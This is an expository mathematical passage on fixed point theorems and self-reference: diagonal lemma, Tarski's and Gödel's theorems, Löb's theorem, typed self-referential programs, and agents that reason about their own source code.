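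There is also a direct proof, which does not need the halting problem. Forster (2021), in *Scott's "A system of functional abstraction" and a variant of Rice's theorem*, suggests that Scott's Berkeley lectures may have been the first to use this technique. Suppose that r decides whether a program computes a function in A. Choose a program a that does and a program b that does not, and let

f(z, x) = {b}(x) if r says yes for z, and {a}(x) if r says no.

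By Kleene's second recursion theorem, there is a program z with {z}(x) = f(z, x) for every x. If r returns yes for z, then z computes the same function as b, so r should have returned no. If r returns no, then z computes the same function as a, so r should have returned yes. The proof of the Scott–Curry theorem is the same, with M₁ and M₀ in place of b and a. *Fixed points and self-reference* (Smullyan, 1984) derives both Gödel's argument and a generalised recursion theorem from a single abstract fixed point theorem.

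These theorems rule out an algorithm that answers correctly for *every* term, but they do not prevent us from settling individual cases. An algorithm may be right whenever it says yes and still miss some terms. For example, we can test whether a combinator has a normal form by checking whether it has a simple type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an algorithm can decide whether a combinator has a simple type, and every combinator that has one also has a normal form. The test misses SII, which is in normal form but has no simple type. It also gives different answers for equal terms, since KI(SII) has no simple type but equals I, which has one. By the Scott–Curry theorem, any test that always gives an answer, never wrongly says yes, and says yes at least once must give different answers for some equal terms.

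## The same construction in arithmetic

In arithmetic, the second fixed point theorem becomes a theorem about sentences. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, the usual rules for calculating with them, and an induction principle for every formula. Its language has no symbols for formulas or proofs, but we can number these as we numbered terms. The numeral for n is 0 with n successor symbols in front, and ⌜A⌝ is now the numeral for the number of the formula A.

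### The diagonal lemma

The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula φ(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, explains the idea without numbers. Given a property p, let s be a sentence with a blank such that s('o') attributes p to o('o') for every sentence o with a blank. Then s('s') attributes p to s('s'). We can do the same in English with a trick of Quine's. Writing the phrase "is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation" after its own quotation gives a sentence that attributes unprovability to itself.

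To do this in PA, we need a function diag. If n is the number of a formula B(x), then diag(n) is the number of B(⌜B⌝), the sentence we get by putting the numeral for n in place of x. A computer could calculate diag, and Gödel showed how to describe such calculations using only addition and multiplication. So there is a formula Diag(x, v) for which PA proves, for each particular n, that diag(n) is the only v with Diag(n, v). The proof then matches the one for combinators line by line:

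| Combinators | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| W = [x]F(App x (Num x)) | A(x) is ∃v(Diag(x, v) ∧ φ(v)) |
| X = W⌜W⌝ | ψ is A(⌜A⌝) |
| X = F(App⌜W⌝(Num⌜W⌝)) | ψ is ∃v(Diag(⌜A⌝, v) ∧ φ(v)) |
| App⌜W⌝(Num⌜W⌝) = ⌜X⌝ | PA proves Diag(⌜A⌝, v) ↔ v = ⌜ψ⌝ |
| X = F⌜X⌝ | PA proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝) |

A(x) means that the formula with number x, applied to its own code, has the property φ. App x (Num x) places a numeral after a term, and diag substitutes one for a variable. The fourth line is a single calculation in both columns. The last line gives an equality on the left but only a provable equivalence on the right, because ψ and φ(⌜ψ⌝) are different sentences. The proof uses very little of PA and works in any theory that can verify the values of diag.

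### Tarski's theorem

Could a formula True(x) hold of exactly the numbers of true sentences? If so, the diagonal lemma for ¬True(x) would give a sentence λ for which PA proves

λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝).

Everything PA proves is true, so λ would be true exactly when True(⌜λ⌝) was false, that is, when λ was false. This contradiction shows that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, which is *Tarski's theorem*.

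For combinators, the evaluator E does what True(x) would have to do in arithmetic, since E⌜M⌝ = M for every M. The liar X = N(E⌜X⌝) caused no contradiction there because a term need not have a truth value. Every sentence of arithmetic is true or false, so such a liar would be contradictory, and arithmetic therefore has no evaluator. For the same reason, arithmetic has no counterpart to the first fixed point theorem, which would give a sentence provably equivalent to its own negation.

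### Gödel's first theorem

Let T be a theory that extends PA and whose proofs an algorithm can check. The proofs also have numbers, so there is a formula Pr(x) meaning "some number is the number of a proof in T of the sentence with number x". The diagonal lemma for ¬Pr(x) gives a sentence γ with

γ ↔ ¬Pr(⌜γ⌝),

and PA proves this equivalence. Suppose that T is sound, so that it proves only truths about the natural numbers. If T proved γ, then γ would be true, and T would not prove it. So T does not prove γ. Therefore γ is true, and T does not prove ¬γ either. This is *Gödel's first incompleteness theorem* for sound theories.

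*On fixed points, diagonalization, and self-reference* (Buldt, 2016) assumes only that T is consistent and that T proves a sentence φ exactly when it proves Pr(⌜φ⌝). If T proves γ, it also proves Pr(⌜γ⌝), which is equivalent in T to ¬γ. If T proves ¬γ, it also proves Pr(⌜γ⌝), and therefore γ. Either way T would be inconsistent, so T proves neither γ nor ¬γ.

Half of Buldt's condition always holds, because T can check any actual proof. The other half can fail, because a consistent theory may prove that a proof exists when there is none. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), T leaves γ undecided exactly when T remains consistent after we add the statement that T is consistent. Rosser avoided this extra condition with a different sentence ρ, equivalent to "for every proof of ρ, there is a proof of ¬ρ with a smaller number".

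If a consistent T proved ρ by the proof with number n, it would also prove that no smaller number belongs to a proof of ¬ρ, and so it would prove ¬ρ. If it proved ¬ρ by the proof with number n, it would also prove that no number up to n belongs to a proof of ρ. T would then prove that any proof of ρ has a number greater than n, and so comes after a proof of ¬ρ, which means T would prove ρ. Both cases contradict T's consistency, so T proves neither ρ nor ¬ρ.

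Undecided sentences can also be described using models, which are structures in which all the axioms of a theory hold. Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, call a theory *incomplete relative to* a sentence if the sentence is true in one model of the theory and false in another. By Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, this happens exactly when the theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation. In a model of T where γ is false, an element other than 0, 1, 2, … satisfies the definition of "number of a proof of γ", and no finite text corresponds to that element.

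The lemma also has uses apart from showing unprovability. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* includes an example from Rohit Parikh, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof with fewer than n symbols". If the sentence had a proof that short, T could check the proof and refute the sentence, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T can therefore prove the sentence by checking every text with fewer than n symbols, but any proof must have at least n symbols. But there is a short proof that a proof exists. If there were no proof, there would be none with fewer than n symbols, and the check would then provide a proof.

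### Is the sentence about itself?

In the introduction to his 1931 paper, Gödel argues that γ is true because it attributes unprovability to itself and is unprovable. *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016) points out that his official theorem does not mention truth, and that this informal argument depends on what it means for a sentence to say something "of itself".

The equivalence alone is not enough for the informal argument. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves that T proves everything. It therefore refutes both 0 = 1 and ¬Pr(⌜0 = 1⌝), and so it proves

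0 = 1 ↔ ¬Pr(⌜0 = 1⌝).

T proves that the sentence 0 = 1 is equivalent to its own unprovability in T. The sentence is unprovable in T, but it is false. The γ from the diagonal lemma avoids this problem because PA, which is sound, proves that γ is equivalent to its own unprovability in T.

The logician Craig Smoryński wrote that the "notion of a sentence's expressing something about itself has not proven fruitful". *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) agrees with Smoryński and Saul Kripke that Gödel's technical results do not need this notion, but maintains that one cannot assess the informal argument without it.

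Trivial fixed points are easy to find. PA proves 0 = 0 and also proves that 0 = 0 is provable, so it proves that 0 = 0 is equivalent to its own provability, but nobody would read 0 = 0 as a statement about itself. For γ, at least, the choice of fixed point makes little difference. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) note in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that, with the usual provability formula, all fixed points of ¬Pr(x) are provably equivalent. They add that this hardly justifies speaking of *the* Gödel sentence, since PA would then have only one theorem, as all its theorems are provably equivalent too.

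The choice can matter for restricted truth predicates. Tarski's theorem allows a formula that defines truth for sentences of the form "there is a number with property P", where a calculation can check P for each number. Every sentence of this form, true or false, is a fixed point of such a formula, so we must decide which one states its own truth before we can ask whether it is provable. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, a summary of joint work with Albert Visser, reports that the natural construction gives a refutable sentence if the coding assigns larger numbers to larger expressions. But provability in a certain weak part of PA also works as a truth predicate for these sentences, and with this predicate the usual construction gives a provable sentence.

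### Kreisel's example

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel replied that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. Halbach suspects that both men had in mind a stricter idea of self-reference than equivalence, which he calls the *Kreisel–Henkin criterion*. By this criterion, a sentence attributes φ to itself if it has the form φ(t), where t is a term without variables whose value is the number of φ(t).

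The ψ in the table begins with "there is a v", so it does not have this form. If we add a function symbol for diag to the language, we can let A(x) be φ(diag(x)) and ψ be φ(diag(⌜A⌝)). The value of diag(⌜A⌝) is the Gödel number of ψ, so ψ meets the criterion.

Unfortunately, so do some very strange sentences. Henkin, who refereed Kreisel's paper, simplified its example as follows. By the construction above, there is a term t whose value is the number of the sentence

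t ≠ t ∧ Pr(t).

Now define Pr*(x) as x ≠ t ∧ Pr(x), which differs from Pr(x) only for this one sentence. Logic alone refutes the sentence, so T does not prove it if T is consistent, and T still proves Pr*(⌜φ⌝) for exactly the sentences φ that it proves. The sentence is Pr*(t), so this refutable sentence attributes Pr* to itself by the criterion. Using "x = t or Pr(x)" instead gives a provable sentence of this kind.

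Applying the standard construction to Pr* gives a different term u, and T proves Pr*(u). So even after we have chosen the coding and the provability formula, two sentences can attribute the same property to themselves while one is provable and the other refutable. Halbach concludes, against Kreisel, that the answer to Henkin's question also depends on how we construct the sentence.

The problem arises because one sentence can be read in several ways. Halbach illustrates this with two sentences, A, which says "A is identical to A", and B, which says "B is identical to A". B attributes identity with A to itself. A can be read as attributing either that property or self-identity to itself, depending on which occurrences of its name we treat as the subject. Grabmayr and colleagues calculate that, by the Kreisel–Henkin criterion, a sentence with n such occurrences can attribute 2ⁿ − 1 properties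 to itself. The term t occurs three times in t ≠ t ∧ Pr(t), so this sentence can attribute seven.

An artificial coding can cause the same trouble. Suppose every sentence has an even number and T refutes Pr(m) for every odd m. If we choose an odd m and make it the new number of the sentence Pr(m), written with a term for m, this sentence refers to itself and is refutable. *Self-reference Upfront* (2020) studies codings with built-in self-reference and shows that a condition called strong monotonicity excludes those in which a numeral directly names the sentence that contains it. However, some codings that satisfy this condition still allow suitable terms to refer to the sentences that contain them, even without a function symbol for diag.

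### Excluding accidents

Grabmayr and colleagues try to separate accidental fixed points from genuine self-reference by looking at the method that produces them. They call a method *uniform* if it builds the term by a fixed series of simple operations, such as substituting, quoting, and applying a connective or function symbol, without inspecting the particular formula φ. The usual construction is uniform:

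φ(x), then φ(diag(x)), then ⌜φ(diag(x))⌝, then diag(⌜φ(diag(x))⌝).

Kreisel's method instead takes a term that already occurs in the formula. A contrived coding also refutes the natural conjecture that a uniform method never produces a term that occurs in φ. Bruni explains in a review of the paper that the conjecture holds if the coding's naming relation is not circular, meaning roughly that no chain of quotations leads back to its starting point. A stronger condition, that no such chain continues forever, excludes another group of accidental fixed points. Grabmayr and colleagues argue that codes must meet this condition to work like quotation marks.

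These conditions restrict the coding and the construction, but not the formula φ. Halbach reports a theorem of Visser's that some formula weakly represents provability but has a refutable fixed point even under the standard construction. A satisfactory account of "the sentence that states its own provability" must therefore also explain which formulas express provability. With the usual formula, the choice of fixed point doesn't matter, because Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question by showing that all of them are provable.

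Luo and Xu, in their paper of November 2026, apply the distinction to a sentence that contains data and refers to its own text in order to read them. Let p be a number, and let R be any arithmetic property. Their sentence G begins with the trivial equation p = p as a tag, followed by a formula that finds the number of G, reads p from the tag, and asserts R of it. PA proves

G ↔ R(payload(⌜G⌝)) and payload(⌜G⌝) = p,

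where "payload" is the function that reads the tag. It follows that G is equivalent to R(p), an ordinary statement about p.

In their example, p describes a logical puzzle with exactly one solution and a way to change one condition so that no solution remains. PA can verify this, so it proves G when the data are correct. Their γ has the same kind of equivalence with its own code but is undecidable, because a proof of γ would contradict γ. Luo and Xu cite the work on self-reference to support their view that one must specify the mechanism of reference as well as the equivalence. They do not test G against the uniformity condition, and G as written does not have the form the Kreisel–Henkin criterion requires.

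### One theorem behind the others

The similar proofs for terms, programs and sentences suggest a common theorem. Smullyan proved one in 1984, an abstract fixed point theorem that belongs to neither logic nor computability theory.

An earlier theorem with the same purpose has a one-line proof. Owings (1973), in *Diagonalization and the Recursion Theorem*, considers a set of objects with a product · and a composition ∘. In a simplified version, we assume that

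(f∘g)·h ≡ f·(g·h)

and that some object δ satisfies δ·f ≡ f·f for every f. Let t be δ·(f∘δ). Then

t ≡ (f∘δ)·(f∘δ) ≡ f·(δ·(f∘δ)) = f·t.

For combinators, the product is application and δ is SII, so t is the familiar SII(BF(SII)). For arithmetic, Owings lets the product of Φ and Ψ be Φ(⌜Ψ⌝) and takes δ to be a formula with δ(⌜Φ⌝) ↔ Φ(⌜Φ⌝) for every Φ. This is a mistake, because taking Φ to be ¬δ would make δ(⌜¬δ⌝) equivalent to its own negation. But his full theorem allows several products, and it covers arithmetic if the product of δ with Φ is the sentence that diag constructs.

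William Lawvere found another common form in 1969 using category theory, an abstract theory of functions. Noson Yanofsky restated it for sets in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*. Let U and V be sets, and suppose that we have a list that assigns a function f_u from U to V to each u in U. *If every function from U to V is on the list, then every function h from V to V has a fixed point.* The proof has three steps:

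1. Let g(u) = h(f_u(u)) for every u in U.
2. Since g is a function from U to V, it is f_c for some c.
3. Then f_c(c) = g(c) = h(f_c(c)), so f_c(c) is a fixed point of h.

For a negative case, let V be {0, 1} and let h exchange 0 and 1. Then h has no fixed point, so no list indexed by U contains every function from U to {0, 1}. Each such function describes a subset of U, so this is Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than elements.

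Combinators give a positive case. Let U and V both be the set of combinators, with equal terms counted as one, and let f_u(v) = uv. Given a combinator F, let h(v) = Fv. Then g(u) = F(uu). This function is on the list because the combinator W from the first fixed point theorem computes it. Taking c = W in step 3 gives WW = F(WW).

The positive case doesn't satisfy the theorem as stated, because most functions on combinators are not on the list. For plain sets, the assumption can hold only if V has exactly one element, since any larger V has a function that moves every element. Yanofsky acknowledges this and notes that the proof needs only the particular function g to be on the list. But then most of the proof consists of showing that g is on the list, which Lawvere's theorem doesn't do. For combinators, abstraction provides the W needed for this, and for sentences, we need a coding and the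 formula Diag.

The set version also obscures the difference between a value and a text. To derive the diagonal lemma, Yanofsky treats equivalent sentences as identical and uses the function that takes ψ to φ(⌜ψ⌝). If φ(x) means "x has fewer than 1000 symbols", this function is not well defined on classes of equivalent sentences, because φ may hold for one sentence and fail for a longer equivalent one. The proof works if we keep the sentences as texts and require g to agree with a formula on the list only up to provable equivalence. Owings's theorem already allows this because it does not assume that equivalent objects are interchangeable.

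Roberts shows in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that the proof needs only part of Lawvere's original setting. It uses the map that takes u to the pair (u, u), but not the maps that discard one part of a pair. For example, consider only functions on an infinite set that take each value finitely often. Discarding one part of a pair is not such a function, because infinitely many pairs share the same first part, but Cantor's argument still works. If a function F from pairs to natural numbers takes each value finitely often, so does the function g(u) = F(u, u) + 1. For every c, g differs at c from the function that takes u to F(c, u). Roberts compares this with fixed-point combinators made from B and Smullyan's warbler, which compose functions and duplicate arguments but never discard one.

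## Löb's theorem: when a theory trusts its own proofs

Henkin asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered yes in 1955, and his argument proves something more general. Let T again be a theory that extends PA and whose proofs an algorithm can check. Write □A for Pr(⌜A⌝), the sentence which expresses in T that T proves A, and write ⊢ A when T does prove A. *Löb's theorem* states that

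if ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A.

A sentence η that states its own provability satisfies ⊢ η ↔ □η. The right-to-left direction is □η → η, so η is provable by Löb's theorem.

### The derivability conditions

The diagonal lemma works for any formula whatever. Löb's theorem also needs three facts about provability, the *derivability conditions*:

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A | If T proves A, then T proves that A is provable. |
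| D2 | ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | T proves that if A → B and A are provable, so is B. |
| D3 | ⊢ □A → □□A | T proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable too. |

D1 holds because any proof of A has a number n, and T can verify by calculation that n is the number of a proof of A. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding the line B gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 stated inside T. It takes the most work because T must prove for all proofs what D1 requires only for a given one.

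D1 applies only to theorems of T, and T does not prove A → □A for every A. If T is sound, the Gödel sentence γ is true but unprovable, so γ → □γ is false.

### The proof

Suppose that ⊢ □A → A. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Pr(x) → A, gives a sentence ψ with

⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → A).

Then:

1. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → A), by the choice of ψ.
2. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → A)), from 1 by D1.
3. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → A), from 2 by D2.
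4. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), from 3 by D2.
5. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. ⊢ □ψ → □A, from 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □ψ → A, from 6 and the assumption ⊢ □A → A.
8. ⊢ ψ, from 7 by the choice of ψ.
9. ⊢ □ψ, from 8 by D1.
10. ⊢ A, from 7 and 9.

*Löb’s Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates ψ with the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". The earlier argument about knowability would prove that he does, but it assumes that provability implies truth for ψ itself. The numbered proof keeps the reasoning in lines 2 to 6 inside the box, so it needs this assumption only for A (□A → A, in line 7).

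Curry's paradox has the same structure without the boxes:

| Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|
| X = "if X, then Q" | ψ ↔ (□ψ → A) |
| X → (X → Q) | □ψ → (□□ψ → □A) |
| X → Q, by contraction | □ψ → □A, by D3 and contraction |
| | □ψ → A, by the assumption |
| X | ψ |
| | □ψ, by D1 |
| Q | A |

The two extra lines on the right move between A and □A. D1 justifies the step from A to □A. The step from □A to A requires the assumption that T proves □A → A, so the result covers only those A that meet this condition, whereas Curry's argument proved every Q.

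Contraction has the same role in both columns, since line 6 uses □ψ twice. Kumasaka and Kurahashi cite a related result of Beklemishev and Shamkanov that in a logic without contraction, a Gödel-style fixed point does not guarantee Gödel's second theorem.

### Gödel's second theorem

Let ⊥ be a false sentence such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves ¬□⊥, it proves ⊥. A consistent theory of this kind therefore does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

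Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose ⊢ □A → A, and add ¬A to T as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□A, which means that T does not prove A. But T fails to prove A exactly when T with ¬A added is consistent, so the new theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so T proves A.

*Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach 2025) states the second incompleteness theorem only for the most straightforward way of expressing consistency. Rosser's idea gives a less straightforward one. Let Pr′(x) mean "there is a proof of x, and no proof of its negation has a smaller number". If T is consistent, the same sentences satisfy Pr and Pr′. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some number n, and checking the numbers up to n shows that none belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. So T proves ¬Pr′(⌜0 = 1⌝), and Pr′ must violate D2 or D3.

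Kreisel's artificial formula Pr* violates D2. It has a refutable sentence R that attributes Pr* to itself. T proves Pr*(⌜0 = 0⌝) and refutes Pr*(⌜R⌝). If D2 held, T would refute Pr*(⌜0 = 0 → R⌝) and so prove that 0 = 0 → R is unprovable. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, T would thereby prove its own consistency.

### Trust

The sentence □A → A expresses trust in T's proofs of A. If T proves A, then it also proves □A → A by logic alone. Löb's theorem states the converse, that T proves □A → A only if it proves A. For example, it is unknown whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Most mathematicians would readily agree that if PA proves the conjecture, then it is true. But PA proves that conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself.

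The restriction also applies to false sentences. A consistent T refutes 0 = 1, but it cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". For γ, the conditional □γ → γ is equivalent to γ itself, because □γ is equivalent to ¬γ, and ¬γ → γ is equivalent to γ.

Löb's theorem does not cast doubt on T's proofs. If T is sound, every sentence of the form □A → A is true, and we can add them all to T as axioms. The resulting theory, T₁, is also sound, and it proves that T is consistent. But T₁ has more proofs than T, so we need a new box, □₁, to express provability in T₁, and Löb's theorem applies to □₁ too. Repeating the step gives a sequence of theories, each of which proves the reliability of the earlier ones but not its own. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle when an agent has to approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

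### The theorem inside the theory

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form of the *Gödel–Löb axiom*:

⊢ □(□A → A) → □A.

Call this sentence B. To prove it, we reason in T and assume □B and □(□A → A). D3 gives □□(□A → A), and with □B and D2 this gives □□A. Applying D2 again to □(□A → A) and □□A gives □A. So ⊢ □B → B, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ B.

The modal logic GL consists of ordinary propositional logic, D1, D2 and this axiom. It has many fixed points, even though it has no codes or diagonal lemma. De Jongh and Sambin proved that if every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) is inside a box, then GL proves B ↔ A(B) for some formula B without p. Bernardi proved that B is unique up to provable equivalence.

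The solution to Löb's equation p ↔ (□p → A) is □A → A. This works because □(□A → A) implies □A by Löb's axiom, and □A implies □(□A → A) by D1 and D2. So ψ, which looks like a statement about itself, is provably equivalent to □A → A, the sentence that expresses trust in T's proofs of A.

### The type of the second recursion theorem

If we read types as formulas, a term of type A is a proof of A. Kavvos (2017), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*, takes □A to be the type of codes of terms of type A. The second fixed point theorem gives, for every F, an X with X = F⌜X⌝. If X has type A, then ⌜X⌝ has type □A, so F must have type □A → A. The theorem therefore turns a term of type □A → A into a term of type A, which is Löb's theorem. If F also arrives as code and the result is to be code, the type is

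□(□A → A) → □A,

the Gödel–Löb axiom. Kavvos credits Samson Abramsky with the observation that erasing the boxes leaves (A → A) → A, the type of Curry's Y.

The derivability conditions now become the requirements for a coding:

- D1: every term M of type A without free variables has a code ⌜M⌝ of type □A.
- D2: App takes codes of types □(A → B) and □A to a code of type □B.
- D3: Num takes a code of type □A to a code of type □□A.

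Let F have type □A → A, and let ψ be a type that amounts to □ψ → A. We can then assign a type to every part of the term X from the second fixed point theorem:

| Term | Type | Line of Löb's proof |
|---|---|---|
| x | □ψ, and so □(□ψ → A) | 3 |
| Num x | □□ψ | 5 |
| App x (Num x) | □A | 6 |
| W = [x]F(App x (Num x)) | □ψ → A | 7 |
| W, again | ψ | 8 |
| ⌜W⌝ | □ψ | 9 |
| X = W⌜W⌝ | A | 10 |

The proof of Löb's theorem and the construction of a term with access to its own code are the same argument.

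Kavvos builds the principle into a programming language, Intensional PCF. In it, "box M" is the code of M. If M has type A whenever z has type □A, then "fix z in box M" has type □A. It reduces to box M with the whole expression "fix z in box M" put in place of z. For a small example, let A be Nat, the type of numbers, and add an operation "size" of type □Nat → Nat that counts the words in a piece of code, ignoring parentheses. Let P be the program

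size (fix z in box (size z)).

The part in the outer parentheses reduces to box P, so P reduces to size (box P). P contains seven words, so P evaluates to 7. P has type Nat and satisfies P = size⌜P⌝.

Kavvos's example is a computer virus. An infection routine, "infect", takes the code of a program that maps files to files, then a file, and returns a file that may contain that code. It has type □(File → File) → (File → File), so A is File → File. Let "virus" be "fix z in box (infect z)". Running it gives "infect virus", a program ready to infect files with its own code.

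Operations such as "size" may examine only code without free variables. Otherwise, a test for whether a term is an application would return false for a variable u but true after we substituted an application for u, so the result would depend on whether we ran the test or made the substitution first. Kavvos finds this fault in an earlier system by Gabbay and Nanevski. With the restriction, he proves a Church–Rosser theorem, so the equations of his language do not make all terms equal. In his thesis, he also interprets the language in a model based on computable functions of numbers, where Löb's rule becomes the type of Kleene's theorem.

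Intensional PCF is inconsistent as a logic. It has an evaluator "eval" of type □A → A for every A, so Löb's theorem gives a term of every type. This term comes from "fix z in box (eval z)", and running it repeats the same calculation forever. Kavvos accepts this because ordinary recursion has the same effect, and he is interested in what the programs compute.

### A quine among types

No simple type ψ can be the same as □ψ → A, for the same reason that xx has no simple type. The solution is again to use a code, by letting a type contain an expression that computes the type's own syntax. Gross and colleagues call this a type-level quine. They carry out the argument in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant whose types can depend on terms. They represent the types and terms of a smaller language as syntax trees, and define □X as the type of syntax trees for terms of type X.

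They give three versions, each with weaker assumptions than the last. The first takes twelve lines and assumes Löb's theorem as a construction, "Löb f", which has type X if f has type □X → X. To show that this assumption is harmless, they interpret every term of the small language in Agda. The value of Löb f is the value of f applied to the syntax tree of Löb f, which is again the equation u = f⌜u⌝. The empty type has no values, so no term of the small language has that type unless Agda is inconsistent.

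This shows only that we may assume the theorem. The second version proves it in about a hundred lines, given a type H with translations in both directions between H and □H → X. The resulting term has the form W⌜W⌝, as in the table above. The third version constructs H from an operation "repr" that adds a level of quotation, like Num. A quine needs a template with a hole for a quoted copy of the template. The template's type would have to mention the type of what fills the hole, which is another template with a hole, and so on forever. Gross and colleagues avoid this by packing each syntax tree with a description of its type, which the program checks when it unpacks the tree. Gödel's coding does not have this problem, because all codes are numbers.

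They also use programs to explain why "provable" works in these sentences while "true" does not. A program can form the type "if this sentence is provable, then X" just by producing its own text and putting □ in front of it. To form "if this sentence is true, then X", it has to evaluate that text, which requires evaluating the same text again, so it never finishes.

If every program in a language stops and Löb's theorem holds for it, the language has no self-interpreter of type □A → A for all A, because applying the theorem to one would give a term of the empty type. Brown and Palsberg nevertheless built a self-interpreter for Fω, a typed lambda calculus whose programs all stop. According to Gross and colleagues, the result doesn't rule it out because its syntax trees have no separate syntax for types.

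### How much self-reference the theorem needs

Another sentence serves as well as ψ. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* uses a sentence χ with

⊢ χ ↔ □(χ → A).

Suppose again that ⊢ □A → A. Since χ is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, the derivability conditions give ⊢ χ → □χ. From χ we get □(χ → A) and □χ, then □A by D2, and then A by the assumption. So ⊢ χ → A, and D1 gives ⊢ □(χ → A), which is equivalent to χ. Therefore ⊢ χ, and so ⊢ A.

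Yuto Ikeda observes in the paper that this proof uses his general fixed point theorem twice. The first application is the diagonal lemma, which gives χ. The second starts from χ and derives ⊢ A from ⊢ □A → A. Ikeda concedes that in arithmetic the second step is only an elementary calculation in modal logic, since his setting there records whether A has a proof but not which one. Where different proofs of A count as different objects, the second application also shows that for every f of type □A → A there is an a of type A with a = f⌜a⌝. In the table of types above, the first fixed point is the type ψ and the second is the term X.

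Ikeda takes this double construction from a 2023 dissertation by Sridhar Ramesh. He also finds it in Russell's paradox, where one diagonal argument gives a sentence equivalent to its own negation and a second derives the contradiction.

In *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026) remove almost all of the logic to see what remains. They use structures that Beklemishev and Shamkanov introduced, in which elements are ordered so that x ≤ y means that y follows from x. Each structure has a greatest element ⊤, a refutable element ⊥, an operation □ for "provable", and an operation ⊠ for "refutable", but no negation or implication. For Löb's theorem, they add conjunction and the condition that if y is provable and y ∧ z is refutable, then z is refutable.

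Without implication, they state Löb's theorem in terms of refutation: if x ∧ ⊠x ≤ ⊥, then x ≤ ⊥. With ¬A for x, this is the usual theorem. They prove it from the assumption that for every x there is a p with

p = ⊠(p ∧ x).

If x is ¬A, the right-hand side becomes □(p → A), so p is Ikeda's χ. For every x, the theorem needs a p that satisfies the equation. If x is ⊤, the equation becomes p = ⊠p, so p is a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is refutable. Kumasaka and Kurahashi recover the equation from that single fixed point only when x has the form ⊠y.

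The converse fails, as they show with a structure in which Löb's theorem holds although ⊠ has no fixed point. Three elements suffice. Let ⊥ < p < ⊤, let □ leave every element unchanged, and let ⊠ take ⊤ to p and the other two to ⊤. Then ⊠ has no fixed point. Löb's theorem holds because x ∧ ⊠x equals p when x is p or ⊤, so only ⊥ meets the theorem's condition.

In GL, by contrast, fixed points follow from Löb's axiom. The difference lies in the theorem's internal form, which we derived by applying Löb's theorem to an implication. These structures have no implication. The internal form of Gödel's second theorem is □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which here becomes ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊤. The three-element structure violates it, since ⊠⊠⊤ is ⊤ and ⊠⊤ is p. The reverse inequality holds in all of these structures, so wherever the internal form also holds, ⊠⊤ equals ⊠⊠⊤ and is a fixed point of ⊠. In arithmetic, this fixed point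 is the sentence □⊥, "T is inconsistent".

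## Agents that reason about their own source code

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. This limit affects agents that search for proofs about their own choices and act on what they find. An *agent* here is a program that takes some input and returns an action.

The second fixed point theorem gives every such program access to its own text. Let F be a decision rule that takes a source code and then an observation. The theorem gives an agent X with X = F⌜X⌝, so for every observation o,

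Xo = F⌜X⌝o.

X therefore applies F to its own code, and every program below that mentions itself by name gets its code in this way.

### The agent that does the opposite

An agent can have its complete code without knowing what the code will do. Let t and f stand for two actions, and let R be a predictor, a combinator that takes an agent's code and returns t or f as its forecast. Suppose that R always answers. The theorem gives an agent

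X = N(R⌜X⌝),

where N is negation. If R predicts t, then X does f, and if R predicts f, then X does t. So R is wrong about X. The same argument showed that no combinator decides truth.

X is still an ordinary deterministic program, and another predictor can predict it correctly. For example, R′ could run R on ⌜X⌝ and reverse the answer. But the same construction then gives another agent that does the opposite of what R′ predicts. The argument also assumes that X has time to run R. If agents must act within a second and R needs a minute, R may predict all of them correctly.

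R can avoid the error if it doesn't always have to give a prediction. The evaluator E, used as a predictor, runs the agent. The agent that does the opposite of what E predicts is the liar again, so the calculation never ends and E gives no prediction.

R could also return a third answer, "unknown", after which X takes some default action, say t. R then makes no mistake, and anyone who reads the two programs can see that X does t. Building this observation into R doesn't help, because X would then consult the improved R and do the opposite of what it predicts.

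Finally, suppose that R returns a probability p that the agent does t. Let X do t if p is less than ½ and f otherwise. R then never assigns a probability above ½ to what X does. If we penalize R by the square of the difference between p and the outcome (1 for t, 0 for f), its best answer is p = ½, which has a penalty of ¼ and favors neither action.

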